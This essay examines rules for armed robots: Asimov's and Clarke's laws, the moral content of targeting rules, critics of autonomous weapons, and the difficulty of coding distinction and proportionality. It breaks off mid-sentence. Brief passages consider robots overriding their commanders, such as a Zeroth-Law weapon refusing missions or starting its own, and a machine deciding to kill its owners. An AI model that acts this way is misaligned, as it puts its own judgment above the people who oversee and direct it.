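# Moral limits in the rules for military robots, and obedience bounded by a mission

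## What rules have been proposed for armed robots, and why not Asimov's?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons are not new. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine waits under water and attacks enemy submarines without a sailor approving each attack, but lets surface ships pass. Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, lists it among weapons already fielded, along with the Aegis system on American warships in its "Auto-Special" mode.

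"Armed robot" is a wider term that covers any mobile machine carrying weapons, whatever its degree of autonomy. A Predator drone may fly part of its route by itself, but if it fires only when a distant pilot decides to, it is an armed robot and not an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, defines a machine's autonomy as the capacity to operate without external control for extended periods, "at least in some areas of operation". Under this definition, a machine can be autonomous in steering but not in shooting.

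Soldiers and armed robots both act on orders, usually as part of a mission. A mission is a task that a commander sets, with an objective and limits on place, time, targets and force (the mission limits). For example, the task might be to hold a river bridge until dawn, firing only at people who attack it and only within 300 metres. "Stop that truck" would be an order within that mission. Rules of engagement are a military's own directives on when and how its troops may use force. They are often stricter than the law, and might require a warning shot at the truck where the law would allow aimed fire at once. Militaries need these rules because a weapon's legality settles little about how it may be used. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances, but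 a soldier can still commit a crime with a weapon that passes.

The laws of war, the international law on how armed conflict is conducted, take precedence over all of this. Three of the duties they impose matter most here.

- **Distinction** is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. The guard on the bridge may fire at fighters who are laying charges under it, and may not fire at people fishing from the bank.
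- **Proportionality** is a ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. One sniper on the roof of a full apartment block is a lawful target, but bringing down the block to kill him would be a crime.
- **Precautions** are feasible steps to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. A crew about to strike an arms depot might wait an hour for the cleaners to go home, and must call off the strike if a school bus pulls in.

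These duties and the rules below concern conduct within a war, which just-war theory calls *jus in bello*. Whether a state is right to fight at all is a separate question, *jus ad bellum*. A soldier defending her country against invasion still commits a crime if she shoots prisoners. One can imagine how a robot on the bridge might detect a white flag, but it is much harder to say what it could detect that would settle whether its side ought to be at war.

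### Rules from diplomats and engineers

States have debated a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on one. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group may also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked instead for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, with restrictions on the rest. About 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus,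 so a single objection could have blocked the plan.

Engineers have proposed a different kind of rule, one built into the machine's design. John Canning of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, who wrote the opening chapter of Dabringer's book with its editor, suggests that a robot acting alone should target weapons (the "bow" or the "arrow") but never the people using them (the "archer"). He arrived at this rule after long discussions with Navy lawyers, who meant to require a human in the loop for any unmanned weapon designed to target people but were more open to machines that target things. Canning's "dream machine" would walk up to an enemy soldier, take his rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces. The rule does not keep people out of harm, however. A submarine counts as a "bow", and Canning accepts in the chapter that some of its crew may die.

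The same chapter describes two other proposals, one that relies on software for moral restraint and one that relies on human operators. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, would build in an "ethical governor", a software component that blocks unlawful fire. The philosopher Peter Asaro would study how human operators make ethical decisions and design the controls of remotely operated weapons around the findings.

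All of these are less famous than three sentences from a science-fiction story.

### The Three Laws

Isaac Asimov worked out his Laws of Robotics in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and first printed them together in the story "Runaround" (1942). In order of priority:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless obedience would break the First Law.
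3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

"Runaround" is about that order of priority. A robot called Speedy, sent to fetch selenium, meets a dangerous gas. It retreats to protect itself, returns to its errand as the danger recedes, and so keeps circling. According to Robohub, the humans then put themselves in danger and tell Speedy that they will die without the selenium, which stops the circling because the First Law outranks the other two. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would never have circled, since an order would always override self-preservation. Clarke (1993) points out in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that Speedy got stuck because Asimov let the laws vary in strength, and the order was weak while Speedy's self-protection was unusually strong. The laws therefore work as weights as much as ranks, even in this first story to print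 them together.

For a civilian robot, the First Law is an attractive safeguard because it stops the robot from injuring anyone on its own initiative and stops a human from using the robot to commit murder. On a weapon, it blocks the machine's purpose. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, points out that nobody puts a Hellfire missile on a Reaper drone to keep humans from harm. Lin and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The First Law would stop the robot from obeying any order to fire at an enemy soldier, even a plainly lawful one.

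The second half of the law, the "inaction" clause, is worse because it would require a robot to shield enemy soldiers from its own side's fire. Even an unarmed military robot would therefore be a liability. Clarke notes that the law gives a robot no way to tell a good person from a bad one, so it may have to stop a victim from fighting back in order to protect the attacker.

(Singer also objected that no technology could build the laws into a machine, and quoted a roboticist who asked how anyone was supposed to program rules written in English. That was a fair complaint in 2009. It has aged badly now that language models take instructions in English, whereas the objection about the Hellfire missile does not depend on technology at all.)

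### What deletion leaves

The obvious remedy is to drop the First Law for military robots and keep the rest. A group convened by two British research councils came close to this in 2010, when it drew up a set of principles partly to update Asimov's laws. It proposed that nobody should design a robot whose only or main purpose is killing or injuring people, unless national security calls for one.

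But removing Asimov's First Law also changes the other two. The Second Law requires a robot to obey humans unless an order conflicts with the First Law, so without the First Law the robot must obey every order. The Third Law requires a robot to protect itself, but the First Law forbids it to do so by injuring a human. Without the First Law, the robot must defend itself even if that means injuring a human, unless it has been ordered otherwise.

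Asimov's robots also obey human beings in general. The laws give no one priority, not even a robot's owner, so one person's order can cancel another's. Singer asks whether he would really want Osama bin Laden to be able to order his robot about. In Clarke's example, an intruder disables a robot security guard by telling it to wait. This defect is easy to repair. Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, replace universal obedience with a duty to respond to humans as appropriate for their roles, and any army would have its robots obey only authorised commanders.

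With that repair, the robot's obedience is unconditional in the sense that matters for weapons, because it carries out every order from an authorised person, whatever its content. Bin Laden can no longer command the robot, but a captain can order it to shoot the villagers.

Lin and colleagues call this arrangement "slave morality". If the robot's one fixed goal is to obey, they argue, then questions about its ethics become questions about its commander's ethics, and robot ethics is no longer a separate subject. They present this as an apparently conclusive reason against building military robots on duty-based ethics, which judges acts by rules rather than results. But the argument applies only to rules that put obedience first. It doesn't apply when something else ranks above obedience, as the First Law did, though clumsily, before it was removed.

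### Asimov's own repairs

Asimov spent decades finding holes in his laws, and a reader might hope that one of his amended versions would suit a weapon.

The first amendment limits the First Law to harm that the robot knows about. A detective proposes it in *The Naked Sun* (1957) after observing that a robot can poison someone if nobody tells it what is in the glass. The amended law takes account of robots' limited information, but it also permits any harm they cause unknowingly, so a criminal can divide a murder among several robots. Applied to weapons, it perversely forbids a robot to fire if it recognises its targets as people, but lets one with poor enough sensors fire at anybody. The same novel describes a crewless warship with a robot brain that assumes all other ships are crewless too, and so destroys them without breaking the law. A builder could get the same result by changing the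 definition of "human". Singer recalls an Asimov story in which robots count only one group of people as human and commit genocide without breaking a law. An army could use either method to build a weapon that obeys the First Law, but the weapon would be unable to tell whom it was killing, which is the ability that distinction requires above all.

The second amendment drops the First Law's inaction clause. In "Little Lost Robot", people work for short periods in mild radiation, and robots keep pulling them out. The managers order robots whose First Law only forbids harming a human being. The rescues stop, but a robot can now let go of a heavy weight above someone, confident that it could catch the weight, and then let it fall. Lin and colleagues give a battlefield example in which a robot starts an automatic firing sequence and a noncombatant wanders into the line of fire. Nothing in the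 amended law requires the robot to stop. The law still forbids lawfully firing at a soldier, because that harms a human being, and it has lost the only part that resembled the duty to call off an attack when the facts change.

In some stories, Asimov lets his robots bend the First Law and harm a few people to save more. "So we go by numbers", a human character explains in one of them. Proportionality instead compares expected civilian harm with military advantage, and it does not count the lives of enemy combatants in the same way as those of civilians. A robot that counted every life equally would refuse many lawful attacks and might accept some unlawful ones.

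The last fix is the Zeroth Law of 1985, which Asimov placed above the other three: a robot may not harm humanity, or let humanity come to harm by failing to act. It is the only formal amendment that permits a robot to kill someone it knows to be human, but only to protect humanity as a whole, which holding a bridge until dawn does not do. When that condition is met, the Zeroth Law outranks the Second, so no commander can call the robot off, and the robot itself has to judge whether the condition is met. A roboticist in the novel objects that one can point to an injured person but not to an injured humanity. Clarke notes that in the later books the law leads to robots managing humans for the humans' own good. An army that adopted the Zeroth Law would get a weapon that refuses ordinary missions and might start its own when it judges that humanity is at risk.

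### Clarke's extended set

Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems specialist, read Asimov's stories as an engineering thought experiment and wrote down the further laws the robots seemed to need.

| Law | Content | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Law | A robot may act only if its actions are subject to the laws | A faulty robot should report the fault or shut itself down |
| Law Zero | Asimov's Zeroth Law | Carried over |
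| Law One | Asimov's First Law, subject to Law Zero | Carried over |
| Law Two | Obey humans, and obey robots of higher rank, unless a higher law forbids it | Large numbers of robots need a chain of command |
| Law Three | Protect robots of higher rank, and protect oneself, unless a higher law forbids it | Subordinates depend on their overseer |
| Law Four | Perform one's programmed duties, unless a higher law forbids it | Constant instruction is tiresome |
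| Procreation Law | Take no part in making a robot that is not subject to the laws | Robots may come to build robots |

Some of these laws would be useful to an army. The Meta-Law and the Procreation Law deal with tampering and faulty copies, and a force with many robots needs to know which robots take orders from which. But Law One still forbids a robot to injure anyone. If an army removed Law One and kept Law Zero to guard against the end of the world, Law Two would again require near-unconditional obedience, now to other robots as well as people.

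Law Four has a separate problem, which may make it the most instructive law in the table for armed robots. It covers a robot's programmed duties, the closest thing in the set to a mission, and ranks them below orders. If a robot's duty is to hold a bridge and an officer orders it to leave and shell a village, the order takes precedence. Under Clarke's ranking, a mission guides what the robot does between orders but doesn't limit what it can be ordered to do.

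Clarke did not offer the list as a solution. Each added law took away some of the simplicity that had made the original three appealing, and he expected any real version to end up as "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program. He concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots, which goes further than his evidence. Asimov wrote laws with gaps because he needed plots, so his stories show how those laws fail, not that all laws must. Clarke's remark about testing is harder to dismiss because it does not rest on fiction. He says nobody can devise an effective test of compliance for complex military systems in hostile surroundings. How much that matters depends on the standard a robot must meet. Lin and colleagues ask only that it commit fewer unlawful acts than human soldiers do.

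Clarke also mentions Algis Budrys's story "First to Serve" (1954), in which the US Department of Defense suppresses a project to build the perfect robot soldier. Its officials reason that a machine with enough discretion to fight well would not put up with its commanders' foolish decisions. Unconditional obedience avoids that problem, but it also means the machine will shoot the villagers when the captain tells it to. This raises the question of whether moral limits can be put back into a weapon's rules once the First Law is gone, and in what form.

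## What would it mean for a robot's rule to have moral content?

Suppose the army gives its robot on the bridge one more rule: do not fire on the wounded. The rule has a basis in the First Additional Protocol, which forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because of wounds, surrender or capture. A wounded soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target, so the rule covers only people whose wounds have put them out of action.

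One could call this a moral rule or a setting, like the 300-metre limit on the robot's fire, depending on what one means by "moral". The *results* of following the rule may match what morality requires. The rule's *terms* may refer to something that matters morally, such as a person's being wounded, which the machine then has to represent in some way. Or the machine may have a moral *motive* for following the rule. People who disagree about whether robots can be ethical often have different senses in mind.

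### One rule in three versions

An engineer can make a robot spare most wounded people without programming it to detect wounds. For example, the robot might fire only at figures that are upright and approaching faster than a walk. People too badly hurt to fight are mostly lying down or crawling, so the robot would spare nearly all of them, and an observer would report that it obeys a rule against shooting the wounded. But it would spare a sniper lying in the grass for the same reason, and it would fire on a casualty whose comrade was carrying him toward it at a run. Its behavior matches morality only while the battlefield resembles the one the engineer had in mind.

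For its rule to refer to the wounded, the robot needs an internal category for them. It might use posture, blood, movement and the presence of a weapon to estimate the probability that someone is too badly wounded to fight, and hold its fire whenever that probability is above one in ten. This robot might spare the wounded man on his comrade's back, because its rule depends on his condition and not his speed. If it shot him, it would have misclassified him, whereas the speed-triggered gun would be working as designed.

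Building such a category is hard. Lin and colleagues ask how a robot would distinguish a surgeon holding a knife over a fallen fighter from someone about to harm him. A shallow version of the category is a list of visible signs, while a deeper one would include the reason for the rule, that these people can no longer fight and so killing them serves no purpose the law accepts. A robot with the deeper version might also spare an airman parachuting from a burning plane, whom the law protects even if he is uninjured.

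But even a deep category doesn't guarantee good results. If a programmer reverses one comparison in the code, the robot will hunt the wounded as reliably as it spared them before.

The motive for obeying a rule is a separate matter. One soldier spares a wounded man because he is helpless and killing him would be murder. Another spares him because a journalist is filming. Both obey the rule, and both know what a wounded man is, but only the first acts for a moral reason. Immanuel Kant made the same distinction with a shopkeeper who charges honest prices because honesty is good for business. The laws of war don't require a moral motive. A court can convict a soldier of shooting the wounded, but nobody prosecutes one for sparing them out of fear of getting caught. If a rule had moral content only when it was obeyed for a moral reason, the rules that human soldiers follow would often lack moral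 content too.

### Kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor sorted machines along similar lines in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

| Moor's kind | What makes a machine one | What it might be on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its use has ethical consequences, whatever its design | A landmine |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design avoids unethical outcomes without any ethical concepts inside | The gun that fires only at upright, fast-moving figures |
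| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical categories and reasons with them | The robot that estimates who is out of the fight |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and can justify them, and it has consciousness, intentions and free will | A human guard |

Moor's example of an ethical-impact agent is the robot jockey that rides racing camels in Qatar. Nothing in its design is ethical, but it replaced the small boys who used to ride. He left open whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent, at the other end of his scale, and thought that engineers should meanwhile aim for explicit ethical agents.

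In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen instead classify machines by who does the moral thinking, and when. Lin and colleagues adopt this distinction. A machine has *operational morality* if its designers foresaw every option it would face and programmed the right response to each. It never weighs consequences or works out which of two conflicting rules takes priority. A machine has *functional morality* if it can assess moral considerations and respond to them itself.

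Operational morality takes fewer resources to build and is easier to check, but Lin and colleagues doubt it will be enough for many robots. Robots are gaining autonomy, they will face situations or uses their designers never anticipated, and their software is too complex for engineers to predict what it will do with new inputs.

How soon this matters depends on where the robot goes. Designers might foresee most of what can happen around the bridge if everyone but the two armies has left, but not if there is an inhabited village at one end. Lin and colleagues similarly would give a robot a "virtuous partial character", with the laws of war standing in for a full morality, and send it only into situations which that character can handle. Limiting the robot's missions therefore reduces the moral judgment its software needs.

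Functional morality still doesn't require a motive. A robot could weigh the wounded man's condition correctly every time without, as far as anyone can tell, caring about him.

### The slave-morality argument

Lin and colleagues argue that an obedient robot has a "slave morality", meaning that its ethics are really its commander's. They start from Kant's idea that a moral agent must be autonomous in a strong sense, which includes choosing its own goals. A military robot may choose the means to its goals but not the goals themselves, and one of those goals is always to obey its commander. It therefore isn't autonomous in Kant's sense, so on a duty-based view of ethics, only the commander's conduct is left to judge.

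They reject this conclusion and count it against duty-based ethics, because people's worries about armed robots concern the consequences of using them, which a strict ethics of duty ignores.

But even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that the robot is not a moral agent, so it makes no sense to praise or blame it. The argument doesn't show anything about the rule. A speed limiter keeps a lorry to the legal speed, however much of a hurry the driver is in, though the lorry itself isn't law-abiding. In the same way, "do not fire on the wounded" can refer to the wounded and stop the gun from firing on them, even in a machine with no ethics of its own.

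A robot that chooses only the means to a goal still makes the kind of choices that the laws of war govern, because the laws on conduct in battle are mostly about means. For example, a commander sets the goal of holding a bridge, but whether to shoot a wounded man while holding it is a question of means.

The robot's ethics need not come from its commander, either. The rule about the wounded might come from a treaty, through a ministry's lawyers and a manufacturer's programmers, and the captain might have no access to it. The ethics in the machine would then belong to human beings, but not to the one giving the orders. If the captain wants the wounded shot and the robot holds its fire, his ethics cannot explain what it did. The argument regains its force if he can switch the rule off, because the rule then protects the wounded only as long as he chooses to leave it on.

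*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) accepts the half of the argument that concerns the robot. It says that autonomous weapons "inherit their goals from us", so they can malfunction or make mistakes but cannot commit war crimes. It quotes the ethicist George Lucas, who holds that morality and legality belong to the whole system and not solely to its machine parts. Its example is Harpy, a munition that circles over a set area looking for enemy radars. If a Harpy struck a radar on a hospital roof, we should question those who chose the area and those who defined the target.

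The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who defends autonomous weapons, also allows that a rule can be moral even if the machine following it is not. He holds that robots could take part in some elements of law and morality without being persons, but in others only if they became persons. It seems that a robot could already take part in sparing the wounded, at least as far as results and terms go, but not in feeling remorse for having shot them.

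### What the critics find missing

Several critics argue that even a robot that kept the rule perfectly would lack something it needs before anyone may let it kill.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes a weapon that acts autonomously from one that has autonomy. The first kind may learn from examples and go well beyond its written instructions, but it remains "an object of its operator's will" and can only mimic a full moral agent. Bellaby argues that an ordinary soldier on a mission is less limited than this. A soldier can always refuse an order, because military training does not build its limits into him as programming does with a machine.

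In Bellaby's view, a machine with real autonomy would have to be able to question everything its makers had told it, including the principles it used for the questioning. This is a severe test, since few soldiers have ever re-examined their most basic assumptions, let alone the principles they would use to do so. He allows that human autonomy comes in degrees.

He doesn't want such a machine in a weapon anyway. If it gave equal weight to every human life, it might conclude that killing its owners would do less harm than killing the enemy. This is a problem for the view that a rule is moral only if the machine has a moral motive for following it. A robot that spares the wounded for its own reasons could also find reasons to stop, so an army that wants the wounded to be safe may prefer a robot with no motives.

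Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn object to the way an autonomous robot kills. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes their 2013 paper *The Morality of Autonomous Robots* in order to reject it. They argue that a mouse can die in a mousetrap but a human being deserves more dignity, and that a robot is something like a high-tech mousetrap, with no concern for dignity or military honour. Honour, in their view, requires a human who risks sacrifice. A better rule about the wounded wouldn't satisfy them, because even a robot that reliably spared people who were out of the fight would kill others without concern for their dignity.

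*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) makes two objections. The first is that moral judgement isn't a computation, so no list of rules can capture it. For example, a bleeding man may be crawling along the bank towards a rifle or towards his dying friend, and no programmer has written down every sign that would tell a sensible person which it is. This objection concerns the rule's results and terms, and better engineering might weaken it but never quite remove it. The second is that a machine that always reached the right answer would still not be acting for the right reasons. Because this objection concerns only motive, making the robot more accurate can't answer it.

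Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, thinks the case for letting weapons choose their own targets in narrowly restricted settings is stronger than other critics admit. His objection starts from Thomas Nagel's account of why some people are off limits in war. On Sparrow's reading, the principle of distinction rests on respect for our enemies' humanity, and sending a machine to kill them fails to show that respect.

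Sparrow acknowledges that the strongest form of his argument depends on regarding the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which an officer kills, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as with keeping one's hat on at a funeral. He still thinks the weaker version is enough to justify a ban, because what we express by our treatment of enemies matters even when convention partly determines it.

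The critics' claims can't all be fully true. For Bellaby, the weapon is an instrument of its operator, and so is the robot in the slave-morality argument. If that is right, Sparrow can't claim that the robot is the killer, which his strongest argument requires. If the robot is the killer, he can still make that argument, but then the robot is more than a mousetrap or a tool.

### Heller's reply

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, answers the critics by arguing that the robot is an instrument. One of them, the former UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns, held that a machine without "morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force. Heller replies that a human being, not the machine, makes the decision to kill. The machine carries out targeting rules that people gave it, for example to fire if the camera image matches one in a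 database with a probability above 95 per cent and otherwise to keep searching.

The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a subtler version of the objection. The person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly which target it will strike, or where or when, and so arguably doesn't apply his intent to each attack. Heller replies that this is equally true of the Mark 46 torpedo, which navies have used since the 1960s and which goes after any submarine in range. It is also true of barrage fire, in which soldiers fill an area with fire without aiming at anyone in particular.

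He treats the appeals to feeling and honour in the same way. Few soldiers in a firefight stop to think about what it means to take a life, and one drone pilot said that remote combat was "like a video game". Honour, as several militaries define it, means fighting within the law, which doesn't require anyone to risk death.

As for dignity, the people under a B-52 at 25,000 feet are as faceless to its crew as a robot's victims are to the robot. Some people might even prefer to be killed by a machine. Heller cites MacIntosh's suggestion that a human killer adds to the victim's anguish because he could take pity and does not. He also cites Jens David Ohlin's suggestion that a machine would not kill out of racial hatred.

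The comparisons with older weapons are effective against critics who accept those weapons, but less so against critics who think that bombing from 25,000 feet also fails to respect people. Heller says that states have used such weapons for decades without significant ethical objection, but many people have objected to one of his own examples, the "signature strike", in which drones attack groups of men who behave like terrorists but whose identities nobody knows.

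The comparisons also help least at close range, where the rule about the wounded matters most. An artillery crew never sees the man on the bridge, but a soldier standing over him might feel sorry for him. Heller answers that complying with the law doesn't require compassion, and that stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good. That may be true on average, but it doesn't help a man whose life depends on one soldier's pity.

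Machine learning adds a further difficulty. The 95-per-cent rule is easy to trace to the people who wrote it, but Sparrow is concerned with weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom they will attack and why. Bellaby points out that a trained system extrapolates from its examples, and that its answers become less reliable the further a situation is from those examples.

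Heller can still say that such a weapon is an instrument, since unexpected behaviour doesn't make a tool an agent. But it becomes unclear what rule the weapon follows. Engineers might train a network on thousands of pictures of casualties and believe it has learned to recognise the wounded, when it has only learned to recognise bandages and stretchers. The robot would then spare men who have seen a medic and shoot those still waiting for one. Nobody would have written that rule, and the army might not discover it until the robot had acted on it.

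Heller admits that he can't refute someone who believes that death by machine is dehumanising and that avoiding it matters more than avoiding mistaken killings. But he doubts that many people hold this view regardless of the consequences, and some of the critics he quotes do not. Purves and colleagues concede that if autonomous weapons could be expected to cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, that reduction might well override the weapons' failure to act for the right reasons. Sparrow says that if such weapons would kill fewer noncombatants than human troops, there would be a strong consequentialist case for using them.

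Heller himself goes further. He reads the First Additional Protocol's requirement of constant care to spare civilians as obliging a state to use an autonomous weapon in place of soldiers if that could reduce civilian casualties. Both his argument and the critics' concessions depend on a claim about results. A robot with no moral motive could achieve those results if its makers managed to turn the laws of war into rules that it reliably followed.

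## Can the laws of war be written as rules that a machine follows?

Lin and colleagues used the laws of war as a substitute for a complete morality because they did not expect anyone to program one into a robot. Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is right, and no control software in 2008 could have implemented any of the competing theories. The robot's software would instead contain the laws of war and the rules of engagement for its mission, and the robot would follow both strictly.

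Programming a robot to follow the laws of war has practical advantages. Engineers don't have to settle whether morality has general principles, because states have already agreed on a set of rules. There are also far fewer laws of war than civil and criminal laws. Since rules of engagement change from mission to mission, an army could load a strict set for a town and a looser one for open desert.

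The laws of war and the rules of engagement can conflict. Lin and colleagues mention rules of engagement that let troops attack across the border of a country they are not at war with, which arguably breaks the law. A robot would need to rank the laws of war above any rules its own army wrote.

The proposal also assumes that the laws of war are worth following. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022), who teaches at West Point, points out that the usual case for law-abiding robots depends on those laws having moral content, so that a soldier who obeys them at least avoids acting immorally. He accepts that a robot must be able to follow the law before anyone could call it ethical, but he doesn't think that following the law is enough.

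### Lawful but wrong

One of Schieman's examples concerns ambulances. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 makes the red cross and red crescent the marks of protected medical vehicles. In counter-insurgency wars, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seem to be carrying away the wounded, because fighters use such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Schieman treats this as legally justifiable, although the people inside are the ones the Convention was meant to help. His legal claim is debatable, since a badly wounded man is out of the fight whether or not the vehicle carrying him is marked.

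An invented case avoids that dispute. A ceasefire begins at dawn. An hour earlier, an enemy soldier leaves his rifle on the bank and wades into the river by the bridge to wash. He is a combatant who has neither surrendered nor been hurt, so the law permits the guard to shoot him. Many soldiers would let him finish washing. A robot whose rules of engagement allow fire at any enemy combatant has no reason to. Stricter rules of engagement would save him, but only if somebody had thought of such a case beforehand. (The proxy is also silent on whether the war is just, so a robot could keep every rule while serving an aggressor.)

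### Fixed rules and learning

Even if the law is an acceptable stand-in, engineers can build it into a machine in more than one way. They can write rules that the robot obeys inflexibly, which Lin and colleagues call a top-down approach. Such a robot behaves badly in situations its programmers did not foresee, and may do something horrible because it sticks to its rules. In a bottom-up approach, the robot learns from trial, error and feedback, as a child does. It has no rule to fall back on when a situation is unlike its past experience, and a trained network produces no explanation of its choices.

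They also consider making the robot basically altruistic and letting it learn the rest, an approach called friendliness theory. This doesn't suit an army, which needs the robot to kill some people. They settle on a hybrid of fixed rules and machine learning, because people acquire moral skill similarly, through inherited tendencies and a great deal of upbringing.

On the bridge, the fixed part might be the rule against firing on the wounded, and the learned part would recognise wounds. This division is sensible because nobody can write down what a wound looks like on camera, and a robot should not have to learn by trial and error that shooting the wounded is wrong. But the rule then protects only the people whom the learned part recognises as wounded.

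Another option is to drop the written rules and train the robot on examples of lawful conduct. Schieman has some sympathy with this, because commanders may only care whether the robot's behaviour complies with the law. But he worries that the robot would learn something that merely resembles the law. It might learn not to target civilians *other things being equal*, when the law always forbids targeting them, and its makers could not see the difference by inspecting the network.

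This is a good reason to keep the rule explicit, but it is weaker for language models, which can reproduce the ban on targeting civilians word for word. That ability doesn't prove that the ban controls what they do.

### Why legal rules are hard to program

Schieman identifies three difficulties in following law, and all of them remain for a hybrid robot.

He calls one the heterogeneity problem, which is that legal rules come in different kinds. Some are commands. Others impose requirements or grant permissions, like the chess rules that white must move first and that a player may castle. Some are concrete and others very abstract. Computer code, by contrast, consists of concrete commands, and an operating system may need around 100 million lines of them.

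On the bridge, "do not fire beyond 300 metres" is a concrete prohibition that the robot can apply with a range-finder. "Take constant care to spare civilians" is an abstract duty that applies all the time. "Combatants may be attacked" is a permission. If a programmer forces these into the form "if this, do that", the permission becomes the command "if combatant, fire", and the robot shoots the combatant washing in the river although nobody ordered his death.

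The semantic problem is that legal words are vague and their meaning shifts. The First Additional Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Suppose an armed drone finds an enemy patrol boat moored among fishing boats, and one more pass to count the people on deck would take four minutes. A strict reading of "reasonable" would require that pass before the drone fires, but a lax one would not. Schieman notes that the rule's whole effect depends on this word, and that people judge what is reasonable partly by social norms, which differ between communities.

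Lethal force also requires a "reasonable" belief that the target is lawful, as Letendre (2020), a military lawyer at the US Air Force Academy, explains in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Letendre adds that a robot decides using a model built from its sensors. If its only sensor were a thermal camera, its model would be a map of temperatures, and a white flag might not appear on it. Firing could then be reasonable given the map but plainly unreasonable to anyone who could see the flag.

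The last difficulty Schieman raises is global reasoning, which is needed because legal rules rarely apply one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 field manual interprets this as a ban on both assassination and offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive". Suppose a commander puts a price on an enemy general's head and orders a robot to escort the man who hopes to collect it. The 1907 text doesn't mention rewards, so the robot would also need the later interpretation, and an update whenever that interpretation changed.

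Letendre gives a case in which two of a robot's rules conflict. A gunman holds a child hostage while shooting at a friendly soldier. One rule forbids the robot to fire at a child, and another permits it to fire at anyone attacking friendly troops. Engineers can give the rules a fixed ranking, let the ranking vary with the surroundings, or have each rule cast a vote. Any of these methods will produce an action, but none by itself accounts for whether the shot is likely to hit the child or whether the soldier could take cover.

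Schieman thinks these problems make legal compliance a much higher standard than it sounds. He doesn't claim that they are impossible to solve, since people manage to do so.

### Proportionality has no number

The ban on disproportionate attacks combines all three difficulties. No treaty gives a ratio at which civilian harm becomes "excessive" relative to military advantage, but a program needs either a threshold or a procedure that works without one.

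A programmer might write the rule as

*H* / *A* < *k*

where *H* is the number of civilian deaths expected, *A* is the military advantage, and *k* is the highest acceptable ratio. *H* is hard to estimate, but at least it has a unit. *A* has none. Destroying a radio mast may be worth a great deal on the night before an offensive and very little a week later, and the robot may not know that there is going to be an offensive. As for *k*, the programmer would have to make it up.

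The legal rule of proportionality can forbid even the smallest bomb that would achieve the goal. For example, the smallest bomb that would kill the sniper on the apartment block may still kill the families on the floor below. Lin and colleagues make the rule look easier to follow because they describe it as using no more force than the goal requires, so that an army may shell a hillside to drive off the enemy but may not use a nuclear weapon. They find it easy to imagine robots doing this at least as well as humans, and perhaps a robot could choose the smallest bomb that will work.

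Armies do use numbers in these decisions, but to determine who must approve a strike, not whether it is lawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the US military's "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths it expects from a strike. According to research it cites, a strike had to be referred to a higher authority, as high as the secretary of defence, if this value reached 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. A strike expected to kill 29 civilians would still be unlawful if its target were trivial, and one expected to kill 36 might be lawful if its target were important enough.

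A robot could follow such a limit by stopping to ask a human whenever expected civilian deaths exceed it. If the limit were zero, the robot on the bridge would refer to a human every shot that it expected to kill a civilian. This avoids calculating *A*, but it fails when the enemy jams the radio, which is one of the situations where an army most wants a robot to act alone.

A simulation in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) illustrates the difficulty of calculating both military advantage and civilian harm. A team of humans and AI had an hour to plan how to suppress an air-defence network without firing on it, and weighed the advantage against the harm to civilians who would lose their fibre connections. The balance was lawful at first but fragile when uncertainty was high. Military advantage in the model depended partly on authority, and its value fell below zero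 while the expected harm stayed high. A different formula for advantage could have given a different legal verdict on the same operation.

### How good must a detector be?

Distinction seems better suited to numbers, because a vehicle is either a military objective or not. Suppose that 100 vehicles cross the bridge in a day and 10 of them are military. The robot's detector flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. On average, it will flag 9.5 military vehicles and 4.5 civilian ones. If the robot fires at all 14, nearly a third of its targets will be civilian.

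The detector is no worse than it sounded. Civilian vehicles are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many mistakes, and the result changes with the traffic:

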